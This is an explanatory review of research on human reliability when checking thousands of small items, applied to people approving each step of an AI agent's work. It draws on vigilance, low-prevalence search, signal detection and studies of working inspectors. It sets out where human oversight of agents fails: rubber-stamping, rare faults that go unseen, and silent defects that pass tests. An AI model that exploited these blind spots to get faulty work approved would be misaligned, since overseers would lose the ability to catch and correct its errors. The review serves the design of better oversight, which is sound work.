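# How reliable people are when they check thousands of small pieces of work

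## What it means to check a small piece of work

AI systems now carry out long tasks largely by themselves, and one proposal for keeping people in charge is to cut each task into small pieces and have a person accept or reject every piece. How well that works depends on how reliably people judge long runs of small items. Researchers have studied this in factory inspectors since the early twentieth century, and later in radiologists, airport screeners and programmers who review one another's code.

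An AI agent (a program built around a language model that can edit files and run commands as well as write text) might build a piece of software in 2,000 steps. Each step could be a new thirty-line function, a change to a settings file or a command to run. After each step the agent stops, and a person looks at what it proposes and accepts or rejects it. A verification judgment is one such decision by a person to accept or reject one small piece of work.

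Thousands of checks is a realistic number for one project. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes how sixteen copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 working sessions. Carlini told the copies to break the problem into small pieces, but automatic tests checked the work and no person approved the pieces. An average session produced about 70,000 tokens (word fragments) of output, so a person approving each action in such a project would probably have to make many times 2,000 judgments.

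### Why people propose cutting the work up

Some tasks are too big for anyone to judge whole. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called these tasks "beyond human scale" and gave economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. They proposed splitting such tasks into smaller questions. Someone choosing between two designs for a city's transit system can ask separately about cost, usefulness and risk, then split cost into construction and maintenance, then ask what comparable projects cost, until each question is small enough to handle. They meant this for training AI systems, which would learn from the person's judgments, but the same reasoning applies to approving a finished system's work.

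In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had a model summarize novels in stages. It summarized short passages, then batches of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People judged each summary against the text one level below it, so they never had to read the whole novel. The team estimated that having people read whole books would have cost more than fifty times as much per judgment. Anyone who doubted a fact in the final summary could also trace it through the intermediate summaries to the original passage.

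A second motive for checking work in small pieces has less to do with size. For many long tasks, nobody can see the outcome for years, or the system can learn to make the outcome look good. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from a research organization that worked on AI reasoning tools, argues that people should then supervise the process and ask whether each step was the right thing to do. For that, each step has to make sense on its own. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) adds that an agent that sees only one tiny step, with one narrow purpose, is easier to audit and has less room to do harm.

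All of this assumes that the task can be divided and that a person can judge each piece separately. Christiano and his co-authors thought this assumption realistic, but a hand-written algorithm split the tasks in their experiments, so they did not test whether people can split real ones. Wu and colleagues left open how far natural tasks can be divided, as did *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* four years later. Carlini ran into a version of the problem when his agents used their compiler on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Some pairs of kernel files failed together although each file worked without the other, so a person who tested either file alone would have found nothing wrong. Some faults in the 2,000-step project may likewise belong to no single step, and a person who checked every step perfectly would still miss them.

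The other assumption, which is easy to make, is that the person judges each piece well. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) describes engineers who design a product, write the inspection procedure themselves and assume that inspectors will be 100% accurate. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) notes that oversight of AI still rests on human judgement in the end. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, takes what seems the right view, that a human check is one more stage of verification and somebody has to establish how reliable it is.

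### Four outcomes and an invented table

Each of the 2,000 steps is good or bad, and the person accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. In most work, the most common outcome by far is that the person accepts a good step. The person can also catch a bad step by rejecting it. Accepting a bad step is a miss, which leaves a fault in the product. Rejecting a good step is a false alarm, which takes time and causes rework.

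The counts below are invented. They describe two projects of 2,000 steps, each with its own agent and its own checker.

| | Project A | Project B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad steps caught | 32 | 40 |
| Misses | 8 | 160 |
| False alarms | 20 | 12 |
| Good steps passed | 1,940 | 1,788 |
| Prevalence | 2% | 10% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 20% |
| Approval rate | 97.4% | 97.4% |

Prevalence is the share of items that are bad, which is 40 of 2,000 steps in Project A and 200 of 2,000 in Project B. The detection rate, called sensitivity in medical papers, is the share of bad items that the checker rejects. It is 32 of 40 in A and 40 of 200 in B. The approval rate is the share of all items, good and bad, that the checker accepts.

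Both checkers accepted 1,948 steps. In A, the agent did good work and an attentive person caught most of the faults. In B, the agent did much worse work and the person missed four out of five faults. A manager who sees only the approval rate cannot tell the two cases apart, although 8% of the accepted steps in B are bad, against 0.4% in A. Watching the rate over time doesn't help much either, because if approvals climb from 90% to 97%, the agent may have improved or the person may have stopped reading. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) similarly point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that when people overrule an agent less and less often, they may be growing more acquiescent.

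The extreme case is rubber-stamping, which means approving items without examining them. A rubber-stamper has an approval rate of 100% and a detection rate of zero, but the share of correct judgments can be almost the same as an attentive checker's. On Project A's steps, 98% of which are good, a rubber-stamper would be right 98% of the time, while the attentive checker in the table was right 98.6% of the time. Reviewers don't have to be lazy to rubber-stamp. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and some means of changing the result, and without these approval becomes largely a formality.

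### Discriminability and criterion

The detection rate is also an incomplete measure, since a checker can reach 100% by rejecting everything. Psychologists deal with this problem using signal detection theory, which they developed for experiments on the senses.

Suppose each step gives the checker an impression of wrongness, which can be weak or strong. Bad steps give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap because some good code looks odd and some bad code looks ordinary. The checker rejects a step when the impression is stronger than a certain threshold, called the criterion. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups. It measures how well the checker can tell bad steps from good ones, regardless of how readily they reject steps. The criterion changes with rewards and penalties, as *Sensitivity to visual features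 in inattentional blindness* explains. For example, a checker whose boss complains about delays will probably want more evidence before rejecting a step.

In the simplest version both groups of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, and two rates are enough to work out both quantities. One is the detection rate. The other is the false alarm rate, the share of good items that the checker rejects. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a paper on visual perception, gives the standard formulas:

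- d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)
- c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here c is the criterion, and z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(1%) is about −2.33. In Project A the false alarm rate is 20 out of 1,960, or 1.02%, which gives a d′ of 3.16 and a c of 0.74. In Project B it is 12 out of 1,800, which gives a d′ of 1.63 and a c of 1.66. The checker in B is worse at telling bad steps from good ones and is also more reluctant to reject.

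Now let the detection rate in Project A drop from 80% to 50%. If the checker can still tell bad from good as well as before and has only become more reluctant, false alarms fall too, from 20 to one or two. If c has stayed put and discriminability has dropped, false alarms rise to about 137. The detection rate is the same in both cases, which is why Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, argue that researchers should not rely on it alone. They add a complication that matters for people who approve nearly everything. When false alarms are close to zero from the start, they have no room to fall, and a more reluctant checker looks just like a less discerning one. (At exactly zero the formulas break down, and researchers commonly add half a case to the empty cell.)

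### Three ways to miss

Checkers often fail to examine an item, although signal detection theory assumes that they do. See and colleagues treat inspection as a search followed by a decision, either of which can go wrong. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes a finer division of misses, which Harold Kundel and colleagues developed by recording the eye movements of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules. In a search error, the clinician's eyes never land on the nodule. In a recognition error, they land on it briefly and move on. In a decision error, the clinician does not report the nodule even though their eyes stay on it or keep returning to it, which suggests that they noticed something.

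The same three failures are possible with code. Say one step changes forty lines, and one of those lines removes a check on who may open a customer's file. Three people approve the change, and the log records their approvals identically. The first clicks "accept" without scrolling that far. The second scrolls through everything and looks at the line without noticing what it does. The third reads the line, sees that the check is gone and wrongly concludes that some other part of the program does the same job.

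Kundel's group used viewing time to separate the second failure from the third. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, they counted a miss as a recognition error if the gaze stayed within 2.8 degrees of the nodule for less than 600 milliseconds, and as a decision error if it stayed longer. This cut-off is rough, because some abnormalities take longer to recognize than others, and *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out that a single limit may therefore put misses in the wrong group. Asking people which parts of an image they looked at is no substitute, since they are surprisingly bad at knowing this, according to Wu and Wolfe.

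Skipping steps also distorts the measures. If the checker in Project A examined every second step with the usual care and approved the rest without looking, the detection rate would halve to 40%. The formulas would give a d′ of about 2.3 and a c of about 1.4, as though the checker had become worse at telling correct steps from incorrect ones and more reluctant to flag errors, even though nothing had changed on the steps they examined.

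### How anyone can know the detection rate

Filling in all four cells of the table requires knowing which items were bad, and kinds of study differ mostly in how they find this out. In a laboratory experiment, the researcher makes the items, knows the answer to each, and can change one thing at a time, such as the proportion of bad items or the length of the session. But volunteers doing an artificial task may not behave like people at work.

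Tests of working professionals come closer to real conditions. See and colleagues describe a research team that set up imitation X-ray stations at real, noisy airport checkpoints and had security officers search images of mock bags, so that researchers could score their performance. Experiments on code review, approving an agent's actions and checking AI reasoning also need material with known faults, which are harder to identify in open-ended work. Any error in the reference answers can make a correct judgement look wrong or hide a checker's mistake. To compare human and AI judgement, Shi and colleagues used only datasets whose reference answers were at least 90% accurate.

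Everyday records hold far more judgments than any experiment, and those judgments come from real work. Researchers can see how many items people accepted and how long they took. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating a drop in review time with a steady approval rate as a warning sign. But for Project B the log would contain only two totals, 1,948 accepted and 52 rejected. Someone could recheck the 52 to separate the catches from the false alarms. To find the misses among the 1,948, another fallible checker would have to repeat the whole job, or someone would have to wait for the software to fail.

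Planted errors are the way around this. A planted error is a known fault added to the items to test whether checkers find it. Mitchell and her co-authors call such items canaries. If the manager of Project B adds 50 of them and the checker rejects 10, the estimated detection rate is 20%. If the 40 real faults that the checker caught are also about a fifth of the total, there were about 200, and about 160 got through. With only 50 planted errors, this estimate is loose. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 11% to 33%, which implies between about 120 and 360 real faults.

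The method also depends on the planted errors being as hard to spot as the real ones. That is difficult to arrange for silent defects, which are faults in work that passes the visible automatic checks. A checker who catches all fifty planted spelling mistakes may still miss every silent defect in the project. Carlini warns that with autonomous systems it is easy to see the tests pass and assume the job is done.

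## Laboratory experiments on long watches and rare targets

Anyone approving thousands of steps would work for a long time and see very few bad ones. Psychologists have studied both conditions in laboratory experiments.

### The clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens for small blips. The observers had long training and good reason to try hard, but they missed more and more blips as a flight went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter about the demands on tank crews.

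In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why. As *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) recounts, he studied the operators' working conditions and then imitated them in a laboratory, with a clock hand projected onto a plain white background. The hand moved round in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. An observer's only task for two hours was to report the double jumps. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

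Psychologists call this fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement, and they have since found it in many tasks. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the decline ends 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, with at least half of the loss in the first 15. On demanding tasks it can start within a few minutes. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field, plots three early experiments with about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two. These observers were missing between 15% and a third of the signals before the decline began, so short shifts alone would not have made them reliable.

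Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. Urging the observers to be especially attentive did nothing, but a telephone call in the middle of the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline. Since a telephone call does little to rest the eyes, the observers had presumably kept most of their ability to see a double jump but had stopped making full use of it.

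### Lost discriminability or a stricter criterion

The decrement could come from a reduced ability to tell targets from non-targets (lower d′) or from a stricter criterion for reporting a target. The difference matters because a checker who has only become more reluctant to report targets might respond to different instructions or rewards.

In 1963, researchers began to separate observers' ability to detect signals from their willingness to report them, and the first results conflicted, as *The vigilance decrement* describes. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became more reluctant to report signals, with no loss of sensitivity (d′). Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that d′ fell in a version of the clock test in which the hand moved smoothly and the signal was a brief pause.

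In 1977 Raja Parasuraman and D. R. Davies proposed that whether d′ falls during a watch depends on the task. In a simultaneous task, everything the observer needs for the judgment is in front of them, as when they see two lights and have to say whether one is dimmer. In a successive task, the observer compares each item with a standard held in memory, such as the usual brightness of both lights. Parasuraman and Davies concluded that d′ falls only in successive tasks that present items quickly, roughly one every 2.5 seconds or faster.

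Parasuraman tested this with sounds in 1979. Some listeners heard bursts of noise and had to report any that contained a tone, a simultaneous task. Others heard a series of tones and had to report any that was slightly louder, so they had to remember the normal loudness. Each task lasted 45 minutes, with 15 sounds a minute for one group and 30 for another. Catches and false alarms both declined in all four groups, which means that listeners became less willing to report a target. But sensitivity (d′) fell only in the group listening for louder tones at the faster rate.

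In a 1995 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), Judi See and her colleagues concluded that people get worse at telling targets from non-targets in many more situations than the 1977 rule allowed. They compared d′, which measures this ability, at the start and end of each watch in 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies from 1980 to 1992. It fell in the vast majority of conditions. The average effect size was 0.73 and the median was 0.55, where 1 would mean a drop as large as the typical scatter in the measurements.

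Presentation speed also had a more complicated effect than Parasuraman and Davies had thought. See's team separated sensory signals, such as a change in brightness, from symbols, such as digits. In successive tasks with sensory signals, the predicted loss grew from almost nothing at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. In successive tasks with symbols, it shrank slightly as the pace rose. Someone reading code works with symbols and often has to remember what a function is supposed to do, so the old warning about fast successive tasks may not apply.

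Pooling cannot remove one weakness of most vigilance studies, however. Observers raise very few false alarms, and Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that a stricter criterion can then be mistaken for a loss of discriminability. Thomson and colleagues argued the same point in 2016 with an experiment that *The vigilance decrement* describes in detail. People watched a stream of words for names of four-legged creatures. For one group, the researchers mixed in lures, the names of creatures without four legs, which people were more likely to report by mistake. d′ seemed to fall over the session when the researchers counted every word, but when they counted only targets and lures, d′ held steady and the criterion became stricter. Fraulini and colleagues disputed both the theory and the method in a 2017 reply, and the history agrees with them that Thomson's group had ignored large parts of the literature.

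Since then the evidence has mostly favored the stricter criterion, along with lapses, which are brief failures to respond to what is in view. McCarley and Yamani (2021) varied the strength of the signals and compared how detection rose with strength early and late in the session. Late in the session they found a stricter criterion, more lapses and some loss of discriminability. Another group applied the same method to a large existing data set and found that lapses accounted for what had looked like lost discriminability. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that in later studies with this method, only the criterion and lapses robustly predict the decrement.

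In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) had people watch a continuous stream of images and call each one short or long. Of the images, 90% stayed on the screen for 1.64 seconds and 10% for 2.04 seconds. The researchers required an answer to every image so that they could tell wrong answers from missing ones. Over successive blocks of about five minutes, people caught fewer of the long images and raised fewer false alarms. Their criterion for answering "long" rose, but their sensitivity (d′) did not measurably change. They also left more images unanswered as time went on, but this did not explain the shift in criterion.

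A stricter criterion is therefore the best-supported part of the decrement. Discriminability may also fall in fast tasks that load the memory. That question will stay open until someone repeats See's survey with methods that avoid the false-alarm problem, as *The vigilance decrement* recommends.

### Depletion, boredom and expectation

Researchers disagree about why people become stricter or lapse within half an hour. *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) describes the majority view among vigilance researchers, which is that watching uses up particular mental resources that recover only when people stop using them. The main rival view is that the task is so monotonous that people disengage from it. The first view suggests giving checkers less to do, while the second suggests they might need more.

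People find watching for rare signals demanding, even though it looks like light work. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports studies in which people rated its mental workload near the top of a standard scale, generally above that of mental arithmetic. In another study, stress hormones rose during a three-hour session. These findings count against the idea that observers are mentally idle. They don't rule out boredom, because frustration was one of the main contributors to the workload ratings, and people in other studies reported feeling more bored as well as more tired.

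Experiments that gave people more to watch have produced contradictory results. In one experiment, observers monitored three displays, and their detection declined from the first signal onward. In experiments with 6 to 36 sources of signals, detection barely declined over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout.

Helton and Russell tried to separate the two accounts by interrupting people in different ways. In their first experiment, 266 students watched a small oval flash on a screen every 1.2 seconds and pressed a key when it appeared 25 millimeters from the center instead of 20. After nearly two minutes, one group rested for about as long, with a countdown showing when they would resume. Another group watched for letters instead, and a third carried on with the ovals. Then everyone did one more block of ovals. The rested group had become slightly better at telling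 the two distances apart, while the other groups had become slightly worse. Responses slowed by 18 milliseconds in the rested group, 33 in the letter group and 70 in the group that had stayed with the ovals. In a second experiment, with 521 students and five kinds of interruption, performance was again best after rest and worst after continuous work.

Helton and Russell argue that boredom explains this poorly, because there is no obvious reason why a countdown should be less monotonous than a memory task. That seems fair, although a rest might still relieve people's boredom with the ovals. Helton and Russell also measured discriminability with A′ instead of d′, which is a problem because simulations that McCarley and colleagues published in 2021 showed that A′ can drop when only the criterion has moved. The whole first session took less than five minutes, much shorter than an afternoon of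 approving an agent's work.

Part of the decrement may come from people learning how rare the signals are, rather than from fatigue or boredom. People tend to start a watch expecting more signals than there are, so they report too many at first. As they learn the true rate, they report fewer, and both their correct detections and their false alarms decline. *The vigilance decrement* describes an analysis of 30 published studies in which Craig (1978) found strong support for this explanation. The paper also agrees with Broadbent's earlier conclusion that no single theory will cover every case.

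In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to say whether one was slightly larger than the rest. A larger disk appeared in 2% to 36% of the rows, depending on the condition. When larger disks were rarer, people caught a smaller share of them and also raised fewer false alarms.

### Searching for rare targets

The signals in those older experiments appeared only briefly. But an airport screener or a radiologist examines an image that stays on the screen until they move on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested whether rarity also matters in this kind of search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, volunteers looked through displays somewhat like those on a baggage screener's monitor, said whether each contained a target, and received feedback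 on their answers. They missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007).

Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Fewer errors still get through in total when errors are rare. At those rates, a person who checks 1,000 items would miss 35 of 500 bad ones at 50% prevalence and 3 of 10 at 1%. But if an agent improved enough to make one-fiftieth as many errors, the number getting past its checker would fall only to about one-twelfth, because the checker would miss a larger share of them.

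Wolfe and Van Wert later explained the effect with two thresholds, the criterion and the quitting threshold. The quitting threshold sets how long a person searches before concluding that there is no target. After a long run of empty displays, people learn to give up sooner, sometimes before they have reached the target.

Eye-movement records support the idea that people stop searching too early when targets are rare. People look at fewer objects per display as targets become rarer, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most misses of rare targets to incomplete search, which corresponds to the search errors Kundel found in radiology. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) disputes this explanation for moving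 displays. Early stopping can hardly explain the whole effect in any case, because slowing people down does not eliminate it. When Wolfe and colleagues gave "speeding tickets" to people who answered too quickly, miss rates stayed fairly high.

The strongest evidence for a shift in criterion comes from *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 62 comparisons of low prevalence (1% to 30%) with medium prevalence (40% to 60%) from 29 publications. On average, the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare, a very large effect for psychology. The shift was larger when the gap in prevalence was wider. There was no reliable difference in d′. It is unclear how this fits with the eye-movement evidence, since objects that nobody looks at ought to lower d′ somewhat, as skipped steps did in Project A. The pooled estimate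 does leave room for a small drop.

The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which often happens when weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also found roughly 140 comparisons that met their requirements but could get usable data for fewer than half.

### Hasty key presses

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of these misses were slips of the hand. Someone who has pressed "absent" forty times in a row may press it once more just as they notice the target. To test this, they asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Depending on the block, 50%, 10% or 2% of the displays contained a tool. Half the participants could press an extra key to reverse their previous answer while the next display was on the screen.

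| Prevalence | Misses, no correction key | False alarms, no correction key | d′ | c | Misses, with correction key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 10% |

The values of d′ and c come from putting the first group's average rates into the formulas from the previous section. Without the key, misses tripled while d′ stayed where it was. (This is rough, because the false alarm rate at 2% prevalence represents only about six false alarms.)

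Before corrections, the group with the key had missed 27% of the rare tools, about the same as the other group. Corrections reduced that to 10%, so people recognized nearly two thirds of their misses a moment after making them. The formulas count a hasty "absent" as reluctance to report a target, even when the person had no doubt that it was there.

Fleck and Mitroff's data don't quite establish their conclusion that prevalence does not influence errors when people can correct themselves. Misses in the correction group still rose from 4% to 10% when targets were rare, and with ten people and only twenty rare targets each, an effect of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

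Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with more realistic images of luggage, in which objects overlap and are harder to identify. People could again correct their answers, but they still missed many of the rare targets. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* summarizes the later evidence as showing that the option to correct had only a marginal effect on difficult tasks. In experiments on matching faces, people compared photographs taken about a year and a half apart. They also missed more of the mismatched pairs when these were rare, even if they could change their answers.

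Slips probably explain much of the effect in quick, easy searches and much less of it in hard ones. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, volunteers took less than three seconds per display on average, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Someone who approves an agent's routine commands with one key works more like the volunteers. Someone who reads a thirty-line function takes longer and has more time to notice a mistake before pressing a key.

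### Feedback and expectations

Many of these experiments told people after every answer whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted considerably more in experiments with such feedback than in those without it. They argue that when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that nothing was there, which teaches people to expect nothing. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, directly compared people who received feedback with people who did not. The 106 people with feedback missed more targets when targets were rare, but rarity had no reliable effect on misses among the 98 without it.

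Without feedback, people can also loosen their criterion as targets become rarer. Levari and colleagues showed people items one at a time from a continuous range and asked them to sort each one into a category. As one category became rarer, people stretched it to include borderline items they would have left out before. A code reviewer who did the same would start to reject harmless oddities once real faults became scarce. In the search experiments, though, removing feedback has mostly just weakened or eliminated the shift toward a stricter criterion.

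The laboratory results may overstate the problem for people who approve an agent's steps, because these people rarely learn about the faults they missed. But they may see the tests pass and the project move forward after each approval. That could teach them much the same thing as being told repeatedly that there was nothing to find, although none of these experiments examined this.

People do not always miss more targets when targets are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no such increase in a search for lesions, even among novices, but suggests the task may have been too easy. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), researchers have found that rarity increases misses among radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and most attempts to reduce this effect have failed.

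### Ultra-rare items

Extremely rare targets are hard to study in a laboratory. If one display in 1,000 contains a target, a volunteer has to search 20,000 displays to see 20 targets. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs of Duke University avoided this problem in 2013 by using data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search simulated X-rays of hand luggage for forbidden items. The game had supplied data from about 200 million trials, according to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science.

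The game had 78 kinds of forbidden item, and 30 of them appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found only 27% of these rare items, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs report that detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency (adjusted R² = 0.92), so detection fell by roughly the same amount each time an item became ten times rarer.

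These percentages describe how often each kind of item appeared, whereas prevalence counts everything that is bad. In breast screening, for example, about 0.5% of mammograms show cancer, but one sign of possible cancer, a distortion in the structure of the breast tissue, appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases. The same distinction probably applies to software, where a reviewer might see a wrong variable name every day and a missing permission check once a year.

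Mitroff thinks the players gave less priority to items they hardly ever saw. They may also have had too little practice at recognizing them, and it is hard to separate the two explanations using the game data. Either way, a checker could have a decent average detection rate and still miss most faults of the rarest kinds. If those include the most harmful faults, the average would be a poor measure of safety.

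### Similarity search

One change in the instructions has considerably reduced the low-prevalence effect. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, researchers asked people to pick out, on every trial, the object that looked most like a target, even if there wasn't one, rather than say whether a target was present. In three experiments, with 41, 40 and 44 adults, people showed strong low-prevalence effects under the usual instructions but no detectable effect with this "similarity search" on the same kinds of display.

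This might help because people have to compare the objects before they can answer, which discourages them from stopping early. They also have no "absent" key to press out of habit. And since they have to choose something every time, they can't respond to rarity by reporting targets less often.

*Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect* points out that real searches often require a yes or a no, such as whether a bag contains a threat. A reviewer could probably name the most suspicious line in every change that an agent proposes, but someone would then have to decide whether that line was actually wrong. In most changes it would not be, so a strict criterion could return at that stage. The method should therefore help more with faults that people never look at than with faults that they see and dismiss.

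### From pictures to code

Most of these experiments lasted from a few minutes to two hours and used simple pictures or sounds. The participants were mostly students or other volunteers with no experience of the task. They knew what they were looking for and could usually recognize it with one glance at the right place. Someone checking code, however, may not know in advance what the fault looks like and may have to reason about several files to see that anything is wrong.

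The classic vigilance decrement probably transfers least well. An observer whose attention wanders for two seconds during the clock test can miss a signal for good, while a line of code is still there when the reader's attention returns. *The vigilance decrement* notes that Broadbent, reviewing the evidence in 1971, concluded that detection does not decline over time when signals persist. A trial with working mammography readers, who also look at lasting images, found no decrement either. But people can still skim a page without taking it in, as when they proofread their own writing and miss an obvious typo. Approvals that have to happen within seconds because an agent is waiting are also closer to the old experiments than an unhurried code review is.

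The effect of rarity is more likely to carry over, because people in those experiments could look for as long as they liked. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable sign that the shift in criterion depended on the kind of image or on whether the searchers were professionals. However, nearly all the evidence comes from visual searches, and a stricter criterion might reduce detection more when faults are hard to recognize. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, where d′ was 3.7, a shift in c from 0.6 to 1.4 lowered the detection rate from 90% to 69%. By the formulas, the same shift would lower the detection rate of a code reviewer with a d′ of 2 from about 66% to 34%.

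Cutting work into small pieces can also lower the prevalence of faults. Project A had 40 bad steps among 2,000, or 2%. If each step were split into ten and every fault ended up in a single piece, there would be 40 bad pieces among 20,000, or 0.2%. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues pooled were between 2% and 5%, and none was below 1%. They note that relatively few studies have gone lower, so there is little laboratory evidence about rates like 0.2%. Smaller pieces might still be worthwhile, because a person is more likely to read five lines to the end than fifty. An experiment could fairly easily measure whether that gain would outweigh the drop in detection when faults are rarer, by giving reviewers the same faulty code in pieces of different sizes.

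## Tests of working inspectors, radiologists and screeners

People who inspect things for a living have more practice than most laboratory volunteers, and they know that a missed crack or tumor can kill someone. Even so, tests on their own kind of work have found miss rates from about 15% to more than 70%. Long sessions seem to harm their work less than the laboratory results suggest, at least when they set their own pace.

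### The 20% to 30% error rate

Writers on industrial inspection often put the error rate at 20% to 30%. See and colleagues cite "The imperfect inspector", a 1975 chapter by Colin Drury and J. G. Fox, for this figure, and add that most inspection tasks are complex enough to produce such rates. They also give a minimum of about one error in 1,000, which applies mainly to very simple accept-or-reject tasks. The minimum comes from the 1983 edition of Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, first issued as a draft in 1980. Deciding whether thirty lines of new code are correct is more complex than those simple tasks, so the higher range is more relevant.

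An "error rate" can be a share of all items or only of the bad ones. The 20% to 30% presumably refers mostly to misses, because when few parts are bad, even an inspector who passes every part has a much lower total error rate than that. Some tasks have higher rates. Leach and Morris (1998), in *Cognitive factors in the close visual and magnetic particle inspection of welds underwater*, reported error rates of 47% for inspecting underwater welds by eye and 24% for inspecting them with magnetic particles, which gather along cracks.

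In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015), See tested whether the usual range holds for people who inspect parts of US nuclear weapons. Eighty-two inspectors each made 140 judgments on foil tabs from components critical to both detonation and safety (See, *Visual Inspection Reliability Study*, 2014, slides on the study's design). All had inspected parts regularly for at least a year, and they trained on the tabs until they were 90% accurate. Each then checked 100 tabs for eight kinds of defect, such as tears, creases and fingerprints, taking about a minute per tab. The other 40 judgments were on tabs that an earlier inspector had been unsure about.

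The inspectors rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly more than the industry average of 80%, but they also rejected 35% of the good ones. In signal detection terms, these rates give a d′ of 1.4 and a c of −0.3, where the negative c means they leaned towards rejecting. Their overall accuracy was at most 85%, whatever share of the parts was defective, which is below the 90% they had reached in training. The difficult second looks may have lowered the results. Early data also showed that accuracy ranged from about 10% for some types of defect to 90% for others.

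A weapons plant may be willing to scrap good parts, but most people directing an AI agent could not reject this much good work. At these rates, someone checking the 2,000 steps of Project A would catch 34 of the 40 bad steps and reject 686 good ones. Suppose they rejected a step only when they were more certain it was bad, so that their false alarm rate fell to the 1% in Project A. If they were no better at telling good steps from bad ones, the formulas predict that they would catch only about 18% of the bad steps.

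### Searching and deciding

Drury's model of inspection, from 1975, explains how a careful person can have a low detection rate. Search and decision both have to succeed, so their chances multiply:

detection rate = chance of finding the fault × chance of reporting it once found

An inspector who finds 60% of the faults and correctly judges 95% of those has a detection rate of 57%. A false alarm also takes two steps, since the inspector has to notice something harmless and then misjudge it. See and colleagues report that this two-step model was later tested on 11 data sets, including some from airport baggage screening, and that its predictions correlated above 0.8 with the actual results in all but one case.

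*Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, measured the two steps separately in working inspectors. Twelve inspectors from four airlines each spent two days inspecting a retired Boeing 737 and a set of test panels. They followed written instructions like those airlines use and worked at their normal pace. The panels imitated a seam in the aircraft's skin, with 117 cracks running out from under the rivets.

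On average, the inspectors found 46% of the cracks in the panels. The best found 77 and the worst 22. Each inspector also wrongly marked between 2 and 40 of the 382 places that had no crack. Inspectors therefore differed widely on identical material. The results don't show that the airlines' aircraft were unsafe, because many of the cracks were shorter than airlines expect their inspectors to find.

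The researchers used video recordings to work out why inspectors missed cracks. If an inspector paused at a cracked rivet and moved their head or flashlight for another look, the researchers counted the crack as found. If the inspector went straight on to the next rivet, the researchers counted the miss as a search failure. The 11 inspectors with usable recordings found 52% of the cracked rivets on average and reported 84% of those they found. Three inspectors reported every cracked rivet they found, but their overall detection rates were only 48%, 53% and 60%.

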